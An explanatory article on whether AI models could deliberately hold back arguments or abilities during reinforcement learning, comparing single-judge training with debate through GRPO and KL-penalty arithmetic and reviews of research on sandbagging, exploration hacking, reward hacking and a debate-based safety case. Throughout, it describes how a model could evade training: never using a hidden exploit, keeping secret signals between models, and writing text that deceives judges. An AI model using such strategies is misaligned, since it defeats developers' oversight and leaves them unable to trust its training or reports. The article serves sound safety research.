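# Could a model hold back its best arguments during training? Debate and single-judge training compared

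## Training with one judge, training by debate, and what holding back means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to write from a huge body of text, to improve its reasoning and conduct. The model produces its own training material, so the training can't reinforce a good answer that never appears among the model's attempts.

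Usually this is only a matter of efficiency, but it becomes a safety problem if a capable model has a reason to hide an ability or an argument. For example, a model might have found a decisive objection to a plan it favours, or it might have worked out how to break into a common operating system and be trying to hide this from its developers. It could do all its other work normally and never reveal that one thing during training.

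How well holding back arguments would work may depend on where the rewards come from. Usually a single judge, human or machine, scores each answer by itself. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of the judge, and one gains what the other loses. Some researchers expect a model that holds back to lose reward to its opponent. Others expect a long contest before a fallible judge to make holding back harder to detect. Another view is that the choice between the two methods matters less than whether the developers have good examples to train on.

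### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard setup. The model in training, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and writes an answer. One such attempt is a *rollout*. The answer then needs a numerical score. For a sum with a known result, a few lines of code can provide it. Most writing and reasoning can't be checked this way, so developers use a *reward model*, which has learned from human or AI comparisons to score answers, or they ask a person or a general-purpose language model for a verdict. The word *judge* covers all of these.

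The last step changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. Lambert gives the general shape of the change as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer the policy gave, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that answer under the current weights $\theta$. The gradient term is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this answer becomes more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the answer was: if it is positive the answer becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less. Many methods use the *advantage* for $\Psi$, meaning how much better the answer did than the average for that prompt. Then the loop starts again with fresh answers from the slightly altered policy, often for thousands of rounds.

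In the formula, $a$ always stands for an answer that the policy actually wrote. There is no term for an answer that the policy could have written but didn't, however highly the judge would have rated it.

### One judge, or a judge and an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the two methods side by side at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, so their set-up is a convenient example of both. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a language model as the judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. They deliberately chose a weaker judge to imitate a future in which an older, weaker model has to supervise the training of a newer one.

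In the single-judge version, the policy reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. The judge reads the question and the visible solution, then votes on whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight votes per solution and averaged them, so a solution with six "correct" votes out of eight earned 0.75.

Debate also starts with the *proposer* writing a solution. A *critic* then reads the question and the solution and writes a critique, and the judge reads the solution and the critique before voting. If the proposer's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$, so the same six votes out of eight give 0.75 to the proposer and 0.25 to the critic. A longer version lets the proposer write a rebuttal before the vote. Each side's private reasoning is hidden from the other side and the judge.

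The debate training uses *self-play*, in which one policy plays both the proposer and the critic. The two debaters share the same weights and differ only in their prompts, and each role gets roughly half of each training batch. The critic therefore has any knowledge the proposer is hiding, and may also have the same reason to hide it.

The debate format varies between experiments. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported experiments with debaters made to hold back on one subject. The critic stated its preferred answer, and both sides could change their answers from round to round. A policy facing a single judge can withhold a good answer or the best argument for it. In every debate format, a debater can also withhold an objection to what the other side has just said.

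### Sandbagging, exploration hacking and reward hacking

Holding back, in the plain sense, is deliberately performing below one's ability. The research literature has two narrower terms for it.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a task or an evaluation. A model that gives wrong answers to exam questions about pathogens in order to look harmless is sandbagging, whether or not any training follows. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) distinguishes hiding an ability from failing to acquire one. A model that hides an ability could still use it later. A model that deliberately avoids learning a skill cannot use it against anyone, but its developers cannot use it either. A debater that withholds its best argument is hiding an ability, while one that deliberately avoids becoming a good critic is failing to acquire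 one.

*Exploration hacking* is specific to reinforcement learning, where "exploration" means trying out varied actions. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, use the term for an agent that strategically alters its exploration during training in order to influence the outcome. Their formal definition requires, first, that on some non-negligible share of the training prompts, the policy produces the behaviour the developers want with such low probability that the rollouts rarely include it. Second, the policy must have the latent ability to produce that behaviour. They suggest two heuristic signs of this ability, which are that a similar prompt brings the behaviour out or that a small change to the weights does. They invite better heuristics, which seems fair, since much depends on what counts as "similar" or "small". But the definition needs some condition of this kind,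 because otherwise every model that is bad at a task would count as an exploration hacker.

The idea is a few years older than these papers. Redwood Research credits some of its arguments to a 2023 post by Evan Hubinger on when developers can trust model evaluations. Jang and colleagues cite the same post for the worry that developers could be falsely reassured when reinforcement learning fails to draw out an ability. In that setting, exploration hacking is a way of sandbagging, because the evaluation consists of training the model to act as harmfully as it can, and the model keeps the training from working.

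*Reward hacking* is nearly the opposite of holding back. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which summarizes the DeepMind work for a wider audience, calls a judge hacked when a policy has fooled it into wrongly giving high reward. A reward-hacking policy scores better than its work deserves. This takes no planning, because training pushes the policy towards anything that scores well, including exploiting the judge's mistakes. A policy that holds back usually scores worse than it could, even though training pushes it to score well. Redwood Research points out that many arguments about dangerous AI assume training makes models perform well by the developers' measurements, so anyone worried about holding back also has to explain why that assumption fails here.

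The two can also occur together. In a companion post on how training removes unwanted behaviour, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe a policy that suppresses some good behaviour and makes up the lost reward by exploiting an error of the judge. Showing the good behaviour would then bring no extra reward, so training would do little to reinforce it even if it appeared by accident.

### Avoiding all reward, or avoiding one thing

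Jang and colleagues classify exploration hacking by how much the policy avoids. In *complete under-exploration*, it avoids high reward entirely. The reward curve stays flat and the training run looks like a failure, which at least gives the developers a reason to investigate.

In *partial under-exploration*, the policy's reward rises during training, but the policy avoids particular behaviors. It may steer towards a mediocre way of doing the task and stay there. Or it may score close to the best possible, but in a way that suits its own preferences and differs from what the developers wanted.

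Hidden arguments fit the partial kind of holding back much better. A debater could argue competently about medicine throughout training, win a fair share of its debates, improve steadily, and never mention one fact about one drug. Its average reward would look normal. To notice the omission, the developers would need to know the best available argument already, in which case they would have less need of the debater.

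### How rare is rare enough?

The second experiment by Brown and colleagues gives a realistic size for a training run. It lasted 256 steps, with 128 debates in each. About 14% of the questions were about health, the subject on which the debaters were instructed to sandbag, so roughly 4,600 debates were on health.

Suppose a policy is hiding one argument, but the argument still appears in each debate with probability $p$, independently of the other debates. Over 4600 debates, the expected number of appearances is $4600p$, and the chance of at least one is $1 - (1-p)^{4600}$. The values of $p$ below are illustrative and don't describe any actual model.

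| Chance of a slip per debate | Expected appearances in 4,600 debates | Chance of at least one | Debates needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0046 | 0.5% | about 3 million |

The policy only has to make mistakes rarely compared with the number of attempts. A policy that slips once in a thousand debates will almost certainly give the training an example to learn from. One that slips once in a million will almost certainly finish training without a slip, and the developers would need some 650 runs of this size to have a good chance of seeing the argument once. The last column is about $3/p$, so if the policy slips a tenth as often, the developers need ten times as much training to have the same chance of seeing the argument.

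The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but it would change during real training. If the argument appears once and wins, it becomes somewhat more likely to appear again, so a few early appearances could make it much more likely. If other arguments keep winning in the meantime, the hidden one may become even rarer without further deliberate suppression.

One appearance of a withheld argument may not be enough either. Brown and colleagues list five things that must happen before training corrects an unwanted behaviour. Training must include prompts on which the behaviour occurs, the policy must deviate from it at least sometimes, the deviation must change the reward, the algorithm must turn that change into an update, and the update must carry over to other prompts. The 99% in the table concerns only the deviation. If the judge doesn't recognise that the newly revealed argument is a good one,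 the reward doesn't increase and training doesn't correct the behaviour. Any of the five steps can also fail because of ordinary flaws in the training, even when no model is holding back.

### What a single success does

Suppose that the good behaviour does appear. How hard does the training push towards it? One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes this easy to work out. It has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

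$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of all the answers in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

If a checker awards 1 for success and 0 for failure, and all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward then doesn't push the policy in any direction, whether the eight answers are honest failures or careful evasions.

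If one of the eight answers succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. The successful answer gets an advantage of $0.875/0.33$, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the success up strongly and each failure down mildly. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the same case because it divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation, but this makes no substantive difference.

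*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of the whole update for a prompt is proportional to that same standard deviation. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers succeed. When one in eight succeeds, it is 0.33, about two thirds of the maximum. So if a policy holds back in seven answers and slips by succeeding in the eighth, the update is still substantial.

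The mistake is hard to get. A group of $G$ answers is useless for learning if it is unanimous, meaning that all the answers succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is now the chance that a single answer succeeds. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and groups of eight, 99.2% of groups are unanimous.

Unanimous groups are also ordinary. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, either all correct or all wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied the all-wrong groups, where the problem is too hard for the model. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage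 points. It mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Some other researchers, whom they cite, have found that longer and carefully controlled training can extend a model's range, so this result doesn't always hold. Still, if a training run fails to bring out a behaviour, that is equally weak evidence that the model is hiding it and that the model lacks it.

Nan and colleagues penalise unanimous failure by adding an imaginary ninth answer with a perfect score when they compute the mean and standard deviation. All eight failed answers then score below average, and the update makes each of them less likely. This pushes the policy away from an evasive answer it keeps giving. But because the imaginary answer has no text, the update doesn't push the policy towards the argument it left out, and the policy could move to a different evasion.

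When a judge replaces the checker, eight answers that all omit the best argument will seldom get exactly equal scores, because averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, produces fractional scores. The advantages are therefore not zero, and the policy learns to prefer the better-scoring of the answers it was willing to give. Training still doesn't reinforce the argument the policy withheld. The same holds for algorithms that don't use groups, such as the one in Brown and colleagues' debate runs, which compared each reward with a running average for the debater's role.

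### When holding back is easiest

The analysis so far has taken the probability of a slip as given. Redwood Research discusses what makes that probability small, and its examples of easy exploration hacking share two properties.

The model can already identify which action would earn the reward, and it is very unlikely to take that action by accident, even when the developers add a lot of randomness to its sampling.

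The main example is a model that found an unknown security flaw in Linux while learning from the system's source code. The developers then train it with a reward for breaking into a Linux machine. The model can save the flaw for later simply by never using it. Choosing words a bit more randomly won't produce a specific flaw in an operating system, so the training accomplishes nothing. A secret password that one model could use to signal to another also has both properties, provided it is long or strange enough never to come up by chance.

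Holding back is harder when the model can't tell which of, say, ten plausible approaches to a research problem is best, because it can't deliberately avoid the best one. According to Redwood Research, it can instead pick one approach arbitrarily and stick to it, so that training never shows how well the other nine would have worked. This "low entropy" strategy is useful only for failing to acquire an ability, since the model doesn't already know the best approach and so has nothing to hide.

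A different problem arises when the hidden answer is similar to answers the policy does give. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so making one answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too, including some the policy has never written. Training cannot directly reinforce an answer the policy never samples, but it may reach that answer in small steps. To hide an excellent answer, a policy may therefore also have to avoid the fairly good answers similar to it, and give up the reward for them.

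Brown and colleagues add that some kinds of failure are easier to carry out than others. A model can always answer A on a multiple-choice test without thinking or slipping up. But to choose a wrong answer every time, it must first work out the right one, which it might then give by mistake.

Some arguments are easier to hold back than others. A counterexample to a proof, or a bug on one line of a very long program, resembles the Linux flaw in that the model either mentions it or doesn't, and is unlikely to find it by chance. General skill at arguing depends on many small choices about what to check and press, and a debater would have trouble suppressing all of them in every debate while still appearing to try. Redwood Research makes a similar forecast. It is pessimistic about getting models to reveal secret signals they already know, but not too concerned about models deliberately performing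 below their potential.

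## What a single judge misses when a model holds back

The effect of training depends both on how often the policy slips and gives an argument it was holding back, and on whether the judge scores that argument highly. If the judge is a reward model, its score depends on the comparisons it was trained on.

### From comparisons to scores

In the usual arrangement, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, set out formally, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person or another model picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers fit a reward model that gives any answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

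$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the judge should be equally likely to pick either. If one answer leads by 1, the judge should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change these percentages. We fit the reward model by adjusting its weights until the percentages match the choices people made. Each time the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, fitting raises $r(y)$ and lowers $r(y')$, with a larger adjustment when the model had given that choice a lower probability.

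The policy then trains against the scores. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use a simple version of this step. They take two of the policy's answers, compute each one's chance of winning from the reward model's scores, and subtract one half. An answer with a 73% chance gets a push of +0.23, and its rival gets −0.23. (They also add a small positive nudge to both, because without it the policy's performance eventually fell apart.)

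Single-judge training can miss a better answer in two ways. The answer may be *unsampled*, meaning the policy never writes it, so no comparison contains it. Or it may be *unrecognised*, meaning the policy writes it but the judge can't tell it from a weaker answer that looks as good.

### Unsampled answers

Suppose a policy answers questions about a drug and always leaves out one dangerous interaction. In every pair the judge sees, both answers omit it. The judge picks the clearer or fuller answer, and the reward model learns to score clarity and fullness.

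The reward model can score any text, so it would still score an answer that mentioned the interaction. It would extrapolate that score from other answers, and the extrapolation might be good if people have preferred safety warnings in other comparisons. But even a high score can't affect the policy's training until the policy writes such an answer.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't solve this, because the fresh answers come from the same policy. Xie and colleagues call this *passive exploration*, because training uses whatever answers the policy happens to produce and has no mechanism to encourage variety.

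### The penalty for straying from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, called the *reference policy*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, training without such a penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. With the penalty, training tries to maximise

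$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The second expectation, known as the KL divergence, grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of doing so.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines, by setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The result is

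$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a hidden answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and earns 1 more reward than every other answer. This assumption is generous, because 1 is the largest lead an answer can have when the reward is a share of the judge's votes, as in the runs of Kenton and colleagues. The odds of the hidden answer against all the others then rise from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-9} \times e^{1/\beta}$.

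| $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ | Odds of the hidden answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | about 1.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | about 1 to 2 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | about 72 to 1 |

Perfectly successful training would leave the policy giving its best answer about once in 45,000 tries with $\beta = 0.1$, but nearly every time with $\beta = 0.04$. The change is abrupt because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, and it happens at about $\beta = 0.048$.

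Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to near certainty adds a KL penalty of about $\beta \times \ln(10^9)$, or $20.7\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 2.07, which is more than the reward gain of 1, so the objective favours leaving the answer hidden. At $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty is only 0.83, so the objective favours revealing it.

All of this can happen even if the model isn't resisting training. If it was already avoiding the answer when the developers copied it to serve as the reference policy, the penalty for departing from that policy discourages it from stopping. Jang and colleagues add that when a policy gives identical answers with identical rewards, the penalty is the only term left in the GRPO objective.

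Making $\beta$ very small has two drawbacks. First, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ drives a policy towards a narrow range of answers when the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Second, the formula uses the judge's score even when the score is wrong. If the judge overrates a bad answer by 1, that answer gets the same 72-billion-fold lift as the good one.

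If the policy never samples the hidden answer, training can't reach even the favourable optimum. The formula gives the endpoint of training with complete knowledge of the rewards, but real training learns them from samples. Xie and colleagues prove that a standard form of online preference training can get stuck this way even with only two possible answers. In their example, the starting policy rarely gives the better answer, and for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds there is a substantial chance that every policy the training produces falls clearly short of the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

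This example is deliberately hard, so it is weak evidence about a typical training run. It does show a trade-off, though. With a small $\beta$, the hidden answer has a large share of the optimum, but passive exploration can also take longest to find it.

Debate training with the same penalty has the same problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) analyses a contest between two players and finds an optimum of the same form, with the expected payoff in place of the reward. It also proves that every answer the reference policy could give keeps some probability, which rules out total collapse onto one answer, but a probability of 2 in 100,000 would satisfy this. An opponent may change the payoff for a hidden argument but not how rare the argument was at the start. The same arithmetic applies to a critic's withheld objection.

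### Unrecognised answers

Suppose the policy does produce its better answer, and the judge compares it with a weaker one that looks just as good. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick each about half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives them equal scores, and the push in the update of Asghari and colleagues is 0.5 − 0.5, or zero, apart from the small nudge. If the weaker answer is more fluent and wins 60% of the time, the better answer gets a push of −0.1, which would make the policy less likely to produce that answer again.

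Recent experiments show that a single judge can fail badly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, although it involves no critic or debate.

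After two rounds of training with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of answers that were correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

Other judges missed the same errors. Zhou assembled a panel of three models from different families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training against the panel's joint verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a larger judge, which was not used in the training, from 56% to 85%.

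The accuracy was this low because Zhou made the models answer tersely, without working through the problem first. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap between its pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points. Only three of five runs with a Gemma model showed the effect, so it isn't inevitable.

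This is evidence that a judge can miss wrong answers, but not that the models deliberately held back. Nothing gave them a reason to hide correct answers, and the format explains why they got so many wrong. A test of deliberate holding back needs a policy that has the better answer and suppresses it, as in experiments that train held-back models under weak supervisors. The result still matters for such a policy because approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a judge can be misled most when the policy is usually wrong. A policy that deliberately gave wrong answers would create that condition itself, and the developers could see a healthy reward curve the whole time.

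In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They treated one large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned a 9 from those judges, while the large model's scores for the same policies fell. Bigger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for straying from the starting model.

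Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better, because the large model's scores rose as well. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policy they examined had learned to write text that deceived the large model too. That policy also did extremely well on part of a public benchmark with a different judge.

Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have predicted much of this. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the large model about as well as the smaller reasoning judges did. The differences appeared only when a policy trained against the judges. Kenton and colleagues also saw reward rise while accuracy fell in their single-judge runs. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge could compare two solutions side by side.

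Zhou found a simple fix for the mathematics problems. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The fix worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, a small judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse with the fix than without it. So the fix is least useful when the policy has information that the judge can't work out, which is also when a withheld argument would matter most.

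### More samples, better exploration and checkable tasks

The most direct way to deal with unsampled answers is to sample more answers per question. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 answers per question. When the number was raised to 512, the model started improving again. An argument that comes up once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers and a 40% chance among 512.

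Their analysis also explains how small samples can do harm. In a simplified model of one training step, the sampled answers always help shift probability from wrong answers to right ones, but the unsampled answers can move either way. If the sample earned positive reward overall, the step lowers the probability of every unsampled answer, including good ones. A policy that keeps scoring well with its usual arguments could therefore unintentionally become even less likely to use its hidden one. Larger samples weaken this effect because they leave fewer answers unsampled.

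Sampling more answers per question has limits. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) raised the number from 1 to 64 on two sets of mathematics problems and got only small improvements. If an answer initially has a one in a billion chance of appearing on each try, the chance of seeing it in 512 tries is still only about 1 in 2 million.

Xie and colleagues try to make the search in preference learning more active by adding a bonus to the training objective. The bonus discourages the policy from giving answers typical of its starting model, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. Under their assumptions, training can then find a near-optimal policy with a manageable number of comparisons, even if the starting model rarely gives good answers.

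*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures a starting model's *coverage* by, roughly, how many answers one must draw from it before a highly rewarded one appears by chance. Active exploration can reduce the number of answers that need a verdict, but the paper proves that in hard cases the number of answers the model must generate still grows with this figure. For the one-in-a-billion answer with $\beta = 0.04$, the model must generate something like a billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

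The method of Asghari and colleagues reduces the number of comparisons the judge has to make. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of every possible pair, and the judge sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. In an experiment with a reward model in place of the human judge, this and their other changes to the training matched ordinary preference training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. But all 16 answers still come from the policy, so the judge won't see an argument the model is holding back if none of them contains it.

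These methods target models that miss good answers by accident. An exploration bonus might work on a reluctant model too, since it changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. However, it favours any unusual answer, and far more of those are useless than contain the missing argument.

Training on tasks with checkable answers works much better against the unrecognised kind. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the known answer and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed. Kenton and colleagues also use training on checked answers as the upper reference for their other methods.

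A checker can't reward an answer it never receives. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on selected biosecurity and coding tasks. The models kept underperforming on those tasks through further reinforcement learning, while still doing well on related ones. Checkers also tend to cover only a small part of what an argument should contain. A program can confirm that a cost estimate adds up, but it will give full marks whether or not the model mentions that the project is a bad idea.

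## The view that an opponent makes holding back costly

A single judge can't reward an argument that the policy leaves out, and often can't tell that anything is missing. Supporters of debate expect that a policy facing an opponent will be more likely to lose if it leaves out its best arguments.

### Rewarding each side for the other's errors

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner.

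In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is winning until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. At each turn, a debater who knows the next fact but withholds it loses. Likewise, if Alice withholds the best destination in her opening answer, Bob can name it and win.

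The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. If it's true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. A debater that withholds a winning objection could do better by using it, so its strategy can't be part of an equilibrium. This is the main theoretical reason to think debate discourages holding back.

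*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) argues that, for problems with a suitable set of debate rules, the player defending the correct answer can always expect a better chance of winning the verdict than its opponent, even with limited computing time.

Irving and colleagues also use logic to show what an opponent adds. Let $H(q, x)$ mean that the judge accepts answer $x$ to question $q$. Training with a single judge looks for any answer the judge will accept, which is $\exists x \, H(q, x)$. With one reply from an opponent, the condition becomes

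$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y)$$

so the answer now has to survive every possible reply $y$. Longer debates add further replies. With perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks could then settle far harder questions than by looking at answers alone.

Under the formula, if the critic holds back some set of replies $S$, the proposer only needs an answer that survives the replies outside $S$. A bad answer then wins if its only refutations are in $S$.

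Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them. The experimenters assigned those roles, and both players used a search procedure to find winning moves, so the result is evidence that an opponent helps when it is trying to win, but not evidence about whether a trained model would try.

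Irving still finds the basic idea promising. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast about Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted state bills with hidden clauses that gave him more power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving argued that the trick would have failed if a second Robert Moses had been on the other side to point out the clauses.

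Self-play can provide an opponent of equal skill, since both debaters are the same model. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But neither equal skill nor access to the other's activations will make a debater speak up if it prefers to stay quiet.

### How much a critic could add

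The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a proposer deliberately gives a weakened answer, and a judge working alone notices the weakness 10% of the time. Now add a critic that exposes the weakness 80% of the time, and suppose the judge believes the critic 60% of the time when it does. The critic only makes a difference in the 90% of cases that the judge would have missed, so the judge now catches the weakness with probability

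$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.532$$

or about 53%. The result depends heavily on both the critic's willingness to speak and the judge's willingness to listen:

| How often the critic exposes the weakness | Judge believes the critic 60% of the time | Judge believes the critic 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% | 14% |
| 80% | 53% | 24% |
| Always | 64% | 28% |

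Suppose also that the proposer earns 0 when the judge catches the weakness and 1 otherwise, and that a full-strength answer would always earn 1. Weakening the answer then lowers the proposer's average reward by 0.10 with a lone judge and by 0.53 with the critic in the first column that speaks up 80% of the time. The critic also has a reason to speak up, because staying silent would cut its average reward in these debates from 0.53 to 0.10.

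This is a good argument for debate if the critic sometimes exposes the weakness. Training can then compare those debates with the ones where it didn't, and reinforce the better-rewarded behaviour. But if the critic never exposes the weakness, the judge again catches it only 10% of the time. The critic misses out on 0.43 in reward per debate, but training can't push it towards that reward because no rollout ever earns it, just as single-judge training can't reinforce an answer the model never samples.

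The illustration also favors debate by assuming that the judge never believes a false criticism. A judge that sometimes believed false criticisms would penalize some full-strength answers too, which would reduce the advantage of giving them.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model trained by debate. All four authors, including Irving, worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

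They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. To show that this is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
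2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because the developers keep training the agent by debate.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess each line. This process would take far too much computation to run, so the developers must show that debate gives nearly the same answers and that the judges make no large systematic errors. For the fourth claim, they assume that every mistake is as harmful as it could be, and argue that successful sabotage would still take more mistakes than the agent is likely to make before the reset.

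Holding back matters most for the first claim. In an approximate global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its expected reward more than slightly by switching to another policy, even one very unlike its current policy. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts.

The first part is that a suitable pair of models exists and doesn't need unrealistic computing power. The hope is to prove this mathematically. The second is that training has settled into a local equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking outputs would be evidence for this. The third is that this local equilibrium is also approximately a global one.

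Two debaters that never mention a certain objection could pass the first two parts. Their rewards would level off and their debates would look competent. Small changes to their policies might not lead either one to raise the objection, so training could settle there. But the critic could earn more by switching to a policy that raises it, so the pair wouldn't be at a global equilibrium.

The third part therefore depends on the models not holding back. Buhl and colleagues' example of exploration hacking is a debater that withholds good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. To rule this out, they require an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the models aren't passing up high reward by leaving strategies untried. They list some early ideas for getting one but don't yet have a working method.

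### Why the authors count this as progress

Buhl and colleagues think the safety case replaces one unsolved problem with another that is easier to work on. Researchers often worry about *scheming*, roughly a model secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate, but it's hard to define precisely enough to test for. For an exploration guarantee, developers only have to establish whether the debater could have earned substantially more reward. If the reward is mostly trustworthy, they don't have to work out the model's aims.

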